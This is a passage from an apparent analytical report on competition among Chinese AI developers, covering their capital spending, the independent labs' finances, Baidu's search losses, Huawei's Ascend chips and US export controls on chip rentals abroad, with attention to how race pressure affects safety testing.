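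An independent estimate lies between the two, giving a ratio of about seven to one. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to spend about $100 billion together in 2026, up from more than $50 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in 2024. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026) reports the estimate and adds that ByteDance rents nearly all of its data centres. Rent is not recorded as capital expenditure, so the comparison may understate how much ByteDance is committing.

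The Chinese spending figures overstate how much computing power the money buys. Alibaba says that its spending rose partly because components became more expensive, and Lau expects equipment prices to stay high through 2027. UDN cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese AI chips cost two to four times as much as imported ones for the same computing power. Tencent's spending grew sixfold in the year to the third quarter, but its computing power probably grew much less.

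Even so, the companies are spending money they would ordinarily keep. *Free cash flow* is what a business has left after running costs and investment. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion yuan (about minus $10 billion) in the third quarter. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, on about four times Tencent's revenue. Without advance payments for computing power, Tencent's free cash flow would have been positive, at 16.9 billion yuan.

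In notes from a management meeting, published for its 28th anniversary, Tencent called the change to AI a matter of life and death and told its main businesses to behave like start-ups again, according to UDN's *騰訊自由現金流負3,000億 AI 建設大增侵蝕資金*. Tencent may have exaggerated to make its staff work harder, but its spending suggests that it believes what it wrote. Its adjusted operating profit fell 6% in the quarter. According to 郑, the profit would have grown 8% without the AI products.

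ByteDance's profits are falling too. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports a single-digit percentage decline in the first half of 2026, even as revenue rose by around 30%. A full year of profit at that level, about $40 billion, would not cover capital spending of $70 billion. This may help explain why ByteDance arranged to borrow $29.6 billion after asking banks for $20 billion.

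ByteDance also competes for staff. The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* reports a plan to give its AI employees 300 million shares whose value tracks only its AI business. The company fell behind after ChatGPT's release, and its co-founder Zhang Yiming has set the team a goal of competing with leading American labs within three years. City News Service reports that he expects the company to reach technical parity only in 2029 or 2030.

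While competition pushes Alibaba to spend more on AI, its investors are pushing it to show restraint. Its shares had fallen about 40% in 2026 by the time of its November results, partly because shareholders worry about how much it spends on AI. It had announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, and in August it sold about $10 billion of new shares to help pay for computing infrastructure. Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, has promised "disciplined investments" and a return to positive free cash flow, which the company expects in the second half of 2028.

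In November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term targets for building data centres. He cited changing rules on computing power in different parts of the world, so the possible cut is weak evidence of whether Alibaba feels less threatened by ByteDance. He still expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports a similar forecast from Tencent, with spending likely to decline afterwards.

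The American companies, by contrast, all expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars. If both sets of plans hold, the gap in dollars will widen. A Chinese company could not match Google's data centres, but it can still hope to match ByteDance's.

### The independent labs

Z.ai and MiniMax applied to sell shares in Hong Kong in December 2025. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of that year, or about 13 million yuan a day. MiniMax lost roughly 3.6 billion yuan in the first nine months, according to Caixin, which is also about 13 million a day. The companies may have spent less than they lost, because losses before a listing can include changes in the book value of investors' shares, which use no cash.

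Alibaba's AI unit lost 10.5 billion yuan in one quarter of 2026, nearly twice what Z.ai and MiniMax lost together over those longer periods in 2025. But Alibaba had 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September (Alibaba, 2026), and its cloud profits covered most of the AI unit's loss. Alibaba can therefore absorb losses from a price war that could put Z.ai or MiniMax out of business.

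A stock market listing makes it easier to raise money, but it also puts a company under more frequent pressure from investors. A private start-up has to persuade investors every year or so, when it needs more funding. Once its shares trade on an exchange, investors can judge every release, delay and rival announcement on the day it happens. A fall in the share price makes it more expensive to raise more money. Z.ai and MiniMax therefore have a stronger reason than before to promise release dates and to keep them.

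Moonshot still depends on private investors. After it lost users in 2025, it had little to show investors except the quality of its models, which may be why it gave up much of its effort to win consumers and concentrated on research. The strategy seems to have succeeded with Kimi K3, at least technically. But the focus on research also leaves Moonshot with fewer ways to recover if a model disappoints, whereas ByteDance could release a poor language model and still have the most popular chatbot in China.

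DeepSeek has neither problem to the same degree, because Liang Wenfeng still controls it and most of his investors are locked in. It sets the price everyone else must beat, and its investors can't easily demand that it charge more, so it could keep its prices low for a long time.

ByteDance had agreed either to go public or to let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes by a fixed date, and it now proposes to postpone that date by four years, to December 2030. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in a $2.8 billion funding round for Kling, a video generator that competes with ByteDance's Seedance. With so much money available from investors willing to wait for returns, weak companies can stay in the market longer than their sales would justify, and prices stay low for companies that need a profit.

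The new American limits on renting chips abroad probably add to the independent labs' difficulties. The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* quotes analysts at the bank Nomura who expect these labs, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, to have more trouble than Alibaba or ByteDance getting the chips to train their next models. An independent lab could therefore struggle most to train a new model at the time when it is under the strongest pressure to release one.

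### Whether more rivals mean more pressure

Gul says Chinese AI companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. On a simple reading of Armstrong and colleagues' model, dozens of competitors should put each Chinese company under more pressure than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face from each other. In the model, the average gap between the most capable team and the next is a quarter of the range of possible capabilities with three teams, and about a thirtieth with thirty.

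But that calculation assumes that every team has the same chance of being the best, and most of the Chinese companies don't. StepFun, for example, supplies models to phone makers such as Honor and Oppo, while ByteDance leads in video. Gul himself expects different companies to come first in different things. ByteDance had 37.5% of the market for renting models to businesses in the first half of 2025. The number of serious contenders for any given prize is probably closer to five than to fifty.

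The releases of summer 2026 show how briefly a developer can hold the lead. If Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.2 by three months for extra testing, the model would have come out in September, after Kimi K3, V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. GLM-5.2 was the best open model in the world when it was released, but by September it would have been behind at least one Chinese competitor on capability and another on price. Z.ai would have lost nearly all the attention that an open release is meant to attract.

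An American lab that waited three months could lose more money than a Chinese one, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan share offerings and hope for valuations of at least $1 trillion, which depend on charging high prices. The comparable sums in China are still small. Tencent says its WorkBuddy is the most used AI product in China by tokens. At its current rate, WorkBuddy brings in a little over $500 million a year, about what Tencent's other businesses earn in a day and a half.

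Chinese independent labs have more close rivals than American labs, spend less time in the lead and have less money to survive a mistake, but American labs have much larger businesses to lose. The formula in the 2013 model doesn't capture this difference in stakes because it gives every race the same prize. The pressure to release on time is probably at least as strong for Z.ai and MiniMax as for OpenAI. It is probably weaker for Alibaba and Tencent, since either could miss a season of releases and remain profitable.

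American labs also compete with Chinese companies. McGrath's company now sends DeepSeek work it would once have given to Anthropic, and every open Chinese model lowers the price an American lab can charge for a model that is no better. Some of the pressure that Chinese companies put on one another therefore reaches American labs too. American companies are also under pressure from the money they spend on data centres. Few Chinese companies face that pressure, because few can afford to spend as much.

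## What Baidu and Huawei gain and lose by competing

Baidu and Huawei both train large AI models but earn most of their revenue from other products. Baidu's largest source of revenue is advertising on its search engine, which chatbots threaten to replace. Huawei sells phones, network equipment and, increasingly, the chips that other AI developers need. A faster race therefore costs Baidu advertising revenue but brings Huawei more chip customers.

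### How AI answers eat into search advertising

Advertisers bid for places in Baidu's search results and pay when someone clicks their link. An AI answer removes much of the reason to click. Baidu is trying two ways of offering AI answers, according to Cheng's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. One puts a picture and a written answer into the search results, and the other is a button in the Baidu app that opens Ernie Bot.

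Suppose 1,000 searches produce 30 clicks on advertisements at 2 yuan each, or 60 yuan. If an AI answer satisfies 40% of people before they reach the links, the same searches bring in 36 yuan. They also cost more to serve, because writing an answer takes far more computing power than looking up links. Baidu could leave the answers out and keep its 60 yuan, but only until its users take their questions to Doubao or DeepSeek. It expects to lose that revenue to rivals anyway, so it has to offer AI answers even though they reduce its profit from search.

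The accounts that Baidu (2026) published for the third quarter show how far this has gone.

| Billion yuan | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 31.2 | 30.8 | −1% |
| Online marketing | 15.3 | 11.9 | −22% |
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0% |
| Research and development spending | 5.2 | 4.8 | −7% |

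Baidu's cloud revenue grew by 4 billion yuan, which more than replaced the 3.4 billion yuan it lost in online marketing revenue. But renting out computing power takes chips, buildings and electricity, and Baidu's cost of revenue rose 9% while its total revenue fell. That left roughly 2 billion yuan less than a year earlier to pay for everything else, including research. Operating profit was 626 million yuan, or 2% of revenue.

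AI may not be the only cause of the fall in Baidu's advertising revenue. *KI-Hammer bei Baidu*, from wallstreet-online, blames weak consumer demand in China, which has led many companies to cut their advertising budgets. But a weak economy can't be the whole explanation, because in the third quarter of 2025 Baidu's online marketing revenue was already falling by 18% while Tencent's advertising revenue grew by 21%.

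Baidu has also lost users. Its app had more than 700 million monthly users at the start of 2026, by Cheng's account, and 604 million in September. Advertisers' budgets don't obviously explain that decline. Some users may have left for short-video or shopping apps rather than chatbots, so the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

Baidu partly confirms that AI answers reduce its income. Revenue from its newer, AI-based advertising products fell 15%, and the company attributes this partly to its decision to put users' experience ahead of making money while it rebuilds search around AI. It also cites the economy and competition.

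### Money for shareholders

Baidu is returning money to its shareholders, which would be strange if it were racing at any cost. It spent $373 million buying back shares between the start of 2026 and its November results, about half of what it spends on research in a quarter. In February it adopted its first dividend policy, and it expects to declare the first payment before the end of the year. Alibaba, by contrast, has sold new shares to help pay for computing infrastructure.

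The fall in research spending is weaker evidence of restraint. Research spending rose 5% from the second quarter to the third. The accounts don't separate AI research from other research, so Baidu could have cut staff on other projects while spending more on Ernie. Companies also record much of the cost of building AI as capital expenditure, separately from research spending.

Baidu could afford to spend more. At the end of September 2025 it held about 296 billion yuan in cash and investments, many times what Z.ai and MiniMax lost that year. If its managers thought a lead of a few months would decide the contest permanently, they would have little reason to buy back shares. They seem to think Baidu needs to stay in the market for years, and in Han and colleagues' model, caution works better in that kind of long race.

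Investors want profits from Baidu rather than breakthroughs. dpa-AFX (2026) reports a quarterly net profit of 1.4 billion yuan, against a loss of 11.23 billion a year earlier. The earlier loss followed a write-down of 16.2 billion yuan on long-lived assets, so the recovery is less dramatic than it looks. wallstreet-online argues that Baidu still has to prove that its AI businesses can make money and permanently replace its advertising income.

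### Baidu's change of mind about open models

Competition has still changed Baidu's conduct, most visibly in early 2025. Until then, Robin Li was one of China's best-known defenders of closed models, which a developer runs on its own servers and rents out. He predicted in April 2024 that open models would fall further behind, and that July he called them an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for something only a fool would pay for. Baidu charged 59.9 yuan a month for the best version of Ernie Bot.

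DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Less than four weeks later, Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would be free from April and that, from 30 June, it would publish the weights of Ernie 4.5, a model it had not yet launched. It published ten versions of the model on schedule. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models helps people to adopt them.

So a single release by a small rival led Baidu to give up its subscription income and a strategy that Li had defended in public. This is one of the clearest examples of race pressure in the Chinese market. The pressure changed what Baidu charged and whom it let use its models, but nobody has shown that it also led Baidu to test them less, and Baidu published the weights more than four months after the announcement.

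Baidu's models have stayed competitive since then without leading. Cheng reports that when the company released Ernie 5.0 in January 2026, it claimed higher scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 High on more than 40 benchmarks, but Google and OpenAI had both released newer models by then. In November 2026 Baidu previewed Ernie 5.5 Flash, which ranked second among open models on a leaderboard that covers only website building. According to wallstreet-online, the launch caused less excitement than earlier generations of Ernie had.

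### Baidu as a supplier

Baidu also designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary, Kunlunxin, which applied on 1 January 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong. A listing would let outside investors pay for chip development that Baidu has had to fund itself. Cheng cites a broker's unverified estimates that Kunlunxin had orders for more than 200,000 of its P800 chips but shipped only about 60,000 in 2025, because Samsung's manufacturing capacity was limited. At 60,000 yuan each, the 140,000 unshipped chips would be worth 8.4 billion yuan, slightly more than Baidu's cloud infrastructure earned in the third quarter.

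Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, is meant for *inference*, the work of running a finished model to answer users' questions. Baidu announced in November 2025 that the chip would come out in early 2026, but now expects it to be ready for volume production only at the end of 2026. The emphasis on inference fits Li's view, reported by Cheng, that the whole purpose of training a model is to use it. It also suits Baidu's need to write answers for hundreds of millions of people who used to be satisfied with links.

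These chips, and the cloud business that rents out computing power, let Baidu earn something from the race even when customers choose a rival's model over Ernie. Its revenue from renting out AI processors rose 191% in a year. Its revenue from outside customers who pay by the token on its model platform rose 1,159%, from a base it doesn't disclose. In November it also opened Token Exchange, a marketplace where other companies can sell access to their models. Huawei has built its whole AI strategy on earning money even when customers choose other companies' models.

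### Why Huawei gains whoever wins

When Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek try to overtake one another, each has to buy or rent more chips. Only one of them can have the best model at any moment, but Huawei can sell to all of them. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Huawei should have almost no enmity toward DeepSeek, because a successful DeepSeek buys more chips.

DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei recently raised the price of that chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Meanwhile, developers have been in a price war over the models that run on such chips. Some of the money developers lose by competing therefore goes to Huawei, which supplies their chips.

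Huawei also faces less pressure from investors than any other large company in the Chinese contest. Its shares are not publicly traded, so releasing a model late cannot lower its share price. Its employees own it through a trade union committee, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds less than 1%. Some scholars doubt that this is real ownership, since employees have a claim on profits but cannot sell their shares to outsiders.

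Huawei spent 179.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, or 20.8% of its revenue of 862.1 billion yuan. That averages 45 billion yuan a quarter, more than nine times what Baidu spends. But Huawei's spending covers phones, telecoms networks, car systems and chips as well as AI models, and the company doesn't disclose how much goes to the models.

The race that matters most to Huawei is the one against Nvidia. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that the goal was for Ascend chips to run every AI model, in China and beyond, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports. Later that month the company set out its schedule:

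- The Ascend 960DT will go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, several months earlier than planned.
- The 960PR, a variant, will follow in the third quarter of 2027.
- The 970 will come in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the generation before.

Huawei also connects its Ascend chips into large clusters called SuperPods, which will soon hold as many as 100,000 chips. A single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, and Huawei hopes to make up for that by using many chips with fast connections between them.

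Releasing a chip several months early is a response to competition, much like releasing a model early, though the risks are different. A rushed chip may break down or disappoint its buyers, but it doesn't itself gain a dangerous ability that nobody has tested. It affects safety indirectly, by letting customers train models sooner.

The main limit on Huawei's gains is manufacturing. It can't make enough chips to meet existing demand, and American controls have cut it off from the newest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Shan and Patel (2026) tested an Ascend 950 and explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks reach the intended specification. Huawei sells the weaker ones too, pairing slower memory with slower processors. While supply stays this tight, a more intense race among developers will mostly raise Huawei's prices, because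 the number of chips it sells can grow only as fast as production.

### CANN and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Chips also need software that translates programs into instructions the hardware can carry out. Nvidia's is called CUDA, and developers have spent nearly two decades writing programs for it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. A developer who moves from Nvidia to Ascend has to rewrite and retest any code that depends on CUDA. This takes months, during which a developer in a close race could fall behind, so race pressure helps keep developers with Nvidia.

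Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN so that outsiders could improve it. DeepSeek has since taken on much of that work. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including TileLang, a language for writing the small, heavily used routines that do most of a model's calculations. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the two companies tuned the software together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. TileLang also works with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple.

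Shan and Patel describe the arrangement between Huawei and DeepSeek as a trade. Huawei has chips but no frontier lab to prove what they can do, and DeepSeek has models but can't buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The arrangement also makes it cheaper for everyone else to switch to Huawei, including DeepSeek's competitors, who can use the tools for free.

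### Pangu and the copying allegation

Huawei has its own family of models, Pangu, which dates from 2021, and has aimed most of them at industries such as mining, railways and weather forecasting. When Huawei presented Pangu 3.0 in July 2023, its cloud chief, Zhang Ping'an, said that Pangu didn't write poems but got things done. Huawei has little reason to worry about losing customers in these industries when ByteDance releases a better chatbot.

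But Pangu also helps Huawei demonstrate its chips. If Huawei can train an excellent model on them, customers have more reason to believe that they can do so too. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) presents a model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips and that performed comparably to DeepSeek's R1 in the company's own tests. The paper's conclusion discusses the chips' capabilities as much as the model.

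This second purpose became a problem in July 2025, shortly after Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model with 72 billion parameters. A group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

HonestAGI had compared how widely the parameters vary in each layer of the two models, a pattern it considered hard to erase with further training. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Critics replied that the same test gives high correlations for models that no one suspects of copying. The result therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove copying.

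Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim the next day. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, that the design contained important innovations of its own, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

An anonymous writer who claimed to belong to the Pangu team soon published an account that contradicted the denial. The writer described a team that was short of working chips, behind its competitors and under constant pressure from managers to catch up. The writer alleged that another group in the lab had responded by modifying Qwen models and presenting them as Pangu, and that the group had been praised for its speed. Discouraged colleagues had reportedly left for companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance.

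Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed who wrote the account or whether it is true, so it can't settle the dispute about Qwen. But its description of pressure inside the lab is plausible, and it would explain why a company with so little to lose from a weak chatbot might still cut corners on a model. The team had to show that Ascend chips could be used to train a model as good as Qwen. If the account is accurate, the pressure led to dishonesty about where a model came from. That also matters for safety, because anyone who tests or regulates a model needs to know which flaws it could have inherited.

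### Beijing's advice on which chips to buy

Chinese officials have been steering AI developers towards domestic chips, which gives Huawei an advantage. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In August 2025 Beijing also cited security and quality when it warned Chinese companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules.

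The advice became firmer that autumn. In September, regulators reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, they reportedly required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and told builders to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects.

American controls limit the best foreign chips a developer can buy, and Beijing's advice discourages it from buying some of the rest. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress on models for a few years in return for an industry that Washington can't cut off. If it were in a hurry to reach the frontier, it would let its labs use whatever chips they could get. Its policy relieves some of the pressure on Huawei by weakening Nvidia in China, but it makes work harder for labs that have to release something soon.

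### What Chinese chips can train

Whether that choice succeeds depends on *training*, the process of building a model, which demands much more from hardware than inference does. In the first main stage, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from trillions of tokens of text. This stage takes most of the computing power. In the second, post-training, developers refine the model to follow instructions, do particular tasks and obey safety rules.

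Inference tolerates faults fairly well, because a broken chip interrupts only the users it was serving. During pre-training, tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, so if one fails, the others may have to wait. A chip that makes small arithmetic errors without failing can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices.

In 2025, DeepSeek followed advice to use Huawei's chips and tried to train its next model on them. The attempt failed and DeepSeek had to delay the release, Semafor reported that August. This set DeepSeek back several months, and the model, V4-Pro, came out in April 2026. DeepSeek used domestic chips to run V4-Pro but not to train it, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026).

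Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was the best evidence in 2026 that Chinese chips could train a large AI model. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips to pre-train the model on over 35 trillion tokens. Shen reports that Meituan didn't name the supplier but used a Huawei program that lets chips communicate with each other, so the chips were probably Huawei's Ascends.

杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan's engineers cut the average daily fault rate during training by more than 70%. They wrote software that resumed training automatically after a failure. They also checked that repeated calculations gave exactly the same result, to catch chips making silent errors.

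杨 reports that LongCat-2.0 was trained on more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips spent about 1.2 million chip-hours on each trillion tokens. DeepSeek needed about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens when it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips in 2024. But V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion. Adjusting for that difference raises the H800 figure to about 234,000. By this rough estimate, Meituan needed about five Chinese chips to do the work of one H800.

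The true ratio may be lower, because the chips may not all have been running at once, and LongCat-2.0 is a larger model overall than V3, which would slow down any hardware. But the H800 was itself a weakened chip from 2023. Chinese chips can evidently train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but a company that uses them needs many more chips, and Huawei can't make enough.

The results were good but not the best available. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports a score of 59.5% for its model, about a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and nearly ten below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan measured most of its own scores and took several of its rivals' scores from their reports, so small differences mean little. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that outsiders couldn't yet download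 the model to check. They now can, but running a model doesn't reveal which chips trained it, so they still have to rely on Meituan's account of the chips.

Engineers have also improved how efficiently Ascend chips train other companies' models. In June 2026 a team that included Huawei completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which was part of the team, explains how the training time was spent.

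The usual measure is *model FLOPs utilisation*, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum computing power that goes into calculations the model needs. With the standard open-source settings, the institute's team got 11.67%. Moving data between chips took more than half of the time. Another large share went to V4's method of picking out the relevant parts of a long text, because the chips' calculating units sat mostly idle while the chips fetched scattered data.

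The team raised the figure to 34.22% by rearranging the work and rewriting the slowest routines. *Pangu Ultra MoE* had reported 30% a year earlier. Meta achieved 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on Nvidia chips in 2024, though Llama 3's simpler design is easier to run efficiently. Much of Ascend's early weakness was therefore in software, which Huawei and its customers can fix, but the remaining gap in the power and number of chips is harder to close.

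DeepSeek now seems ready to try training on Ascend chips again. It plans to use them for its next model, V5, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). On 1 December it also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend. Shares in several companies linked to Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a report in a state-run newspaper. But DeepInfer is for inference, which Ascend chips were already known to handle well. Training V5 on them would be the real test, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it plans to do so.

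The evidence on Z.ai is less clear. In January 2026, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. Some press reports then said the same of GLM-5, its large language model, but *SLAI T-Rex* lists GLM-5 among models whose developers relied on hardware like Nvidia's or Google's. Training an image generator is a much smaller undertaking than training a frontier language model, so Z.ai's confirmed success with GLM-Image doesn't show that it could train GLM-5.5 without Nvidia.

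Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western levels of performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects developers who have already adapted to domestic chips to have a head start, but he also expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term. Both of Chan's predictions could be right, since a lab can become safer from American export rules while falling further behind.

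### Baidu and Google, Huawei and Nvidia

Google is Baidu's closest American counterpart. Both earn most of their advertising money from search, build their own models and chips, and rent out computing power. Cheng compares Baidu's decision to put Ernie inside its main app with Google's decision to build Gemini into Gmail and Android.

Despite the similarities between Baidu and Google, Baidu's online marketing revenue fell 18% in the third quarter of 2025, while Google's search revenue rose about 15%. AI answers don't have to ruin a search business, so Baidu's decline must be partly due to its own weaknesses or its market. Google also has about 28 times Baidu's revenue and controls Android, so it can put its assistant in front of people who never open a search page.

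Nearly all of the pressure on Baidu's search business comes from other Chinese companies, because Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. Tencent is said to be preparing an AI search engine. Apple picked Google's Gemini in January 2026 to power a new version of Siri, but for China it had considered Baidu. Lim relays a report from early 2025 that Apple had trouble making Baidu's model work on iPhones and was looking at Alibaba instead. By November 2026 Apple was testing its AI features in China with Alibaba's Qwen, TechNode reports.

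Like Huawei, Nvidia sells chips to competing labs and gains when they all spend more. It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it publishes its own models but doesn't need them to be the best. Neither company would suffer much if it held back a model for three months of testing. A slowdown by every developer would hurt both companies more, because it would reduce orders for chips.

The table compares the four companies. The entries are judgements, since none of them publishes figures for such cases.

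| Company | What it loses if it alone delays a model | What it loses if all developers slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Some users and cloud customers | Growth in its cloud business, though its search advertising might decline more slowly |
| Google | Users, cloud customers and possibly its place at the frontier | Part of the return on its data centres |
| Huawei | Little, unless the delay makes buyers doubt Ascend | Some chip orders |
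| Nvidia | Almost nothing | Most of its growth |

Three differences between Huawei and Nvidia affect the last column. Data centres bring in about nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, while Huawei earns most of its money from phones and network equipment. Nvidia can have its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, the world's most advanced chip manufacturer, but American rules bar Huawei from doing so. Huawei also runs a cloud service that competes with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, so some of its largest potential customers have a reason to develop their own chips or buy from someone else.

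A slowdown would hurt Nvidia sooner than Huawei. Huawei has more orders than it can fill and could spend the first months working through them. After that, Beijing would still want domestic chips in the data centres it pays for.

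## Chips, distillation and the gap with American models

Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace the ones Chinese developers get from Nvidia, so how fast those developers can release models depends partly on what US officials allow Nvidia to sell them. A lab may be eager to overtake a rival but lack the chips to train its next model. The shortage slows the lab down but doesn't relieve the pressure to compete, and can also leave less compute for precautions.

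Suppose a lab with 1,000 chips needs six months to train a model and then two weeks of the whole cluster's time to test it. With 500 chips, training takes a year and the same tests take four weeks. Testing still uses the same share of the lab's compute, but it delays the release for twice as long, which gives a rival that has kept its chips two extra weeks. But the lab's safety staff also have more time to examine early versions of the model during training.

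In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect of a chip shortage depends on how much it hurts each lab. If two Chinese labs have capabilities of 1 and 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. A shortage that takes 0.3 off both labs leaves the gap at 0.2 and the safety level unchanged. If the shortage halves both capabilities, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. If it hurts only the follower, the gap widens and the leader can be more careful. American rules have hurt some Chinese labs much more than others because the labs get their compute from different places.

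### Importing chips

The simplest way to get compute is to buy chips and bring them to China. The United States announced broad controls on such sales on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. The 2023 rule tightened the 2022 controls.

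The tighter rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are delivered. ByteDance therefore can't avoid the controls by having chips sent to a subsidiary in Malaysia. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reports that the bureau confirmed the requirement in May 2026, after some doubt about whether it still applied following a policy change the year before.

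Washington has since relaxed its policy on some chips. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions are strict, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient, an outside party in the United States must test the chips, and the exporter must have checks on who the customer is and who could use the chips remotely. Beijing's advice to avoid several Nvidia products also limits imports.

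### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can also rent chips that stay in another country. It sends its data and programs to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, trains the model there, and downloads the finished parameters.

Supplying Chinese companies with computing power abroad became a large business. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly listed among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

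For years it was unclear whether this was legal. The bureau had once advised that a company selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because it shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 it warned that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies would now be a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, according to National Law Review. Yet it had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it wasn't sure it had that authority.

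The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". The rule applies to data centres in every country outside the United States, and also covers companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. It says it is concerned that such computing power could train models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage.

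The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of calculations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so it would take roughly 750 H100s to reach the threshold.

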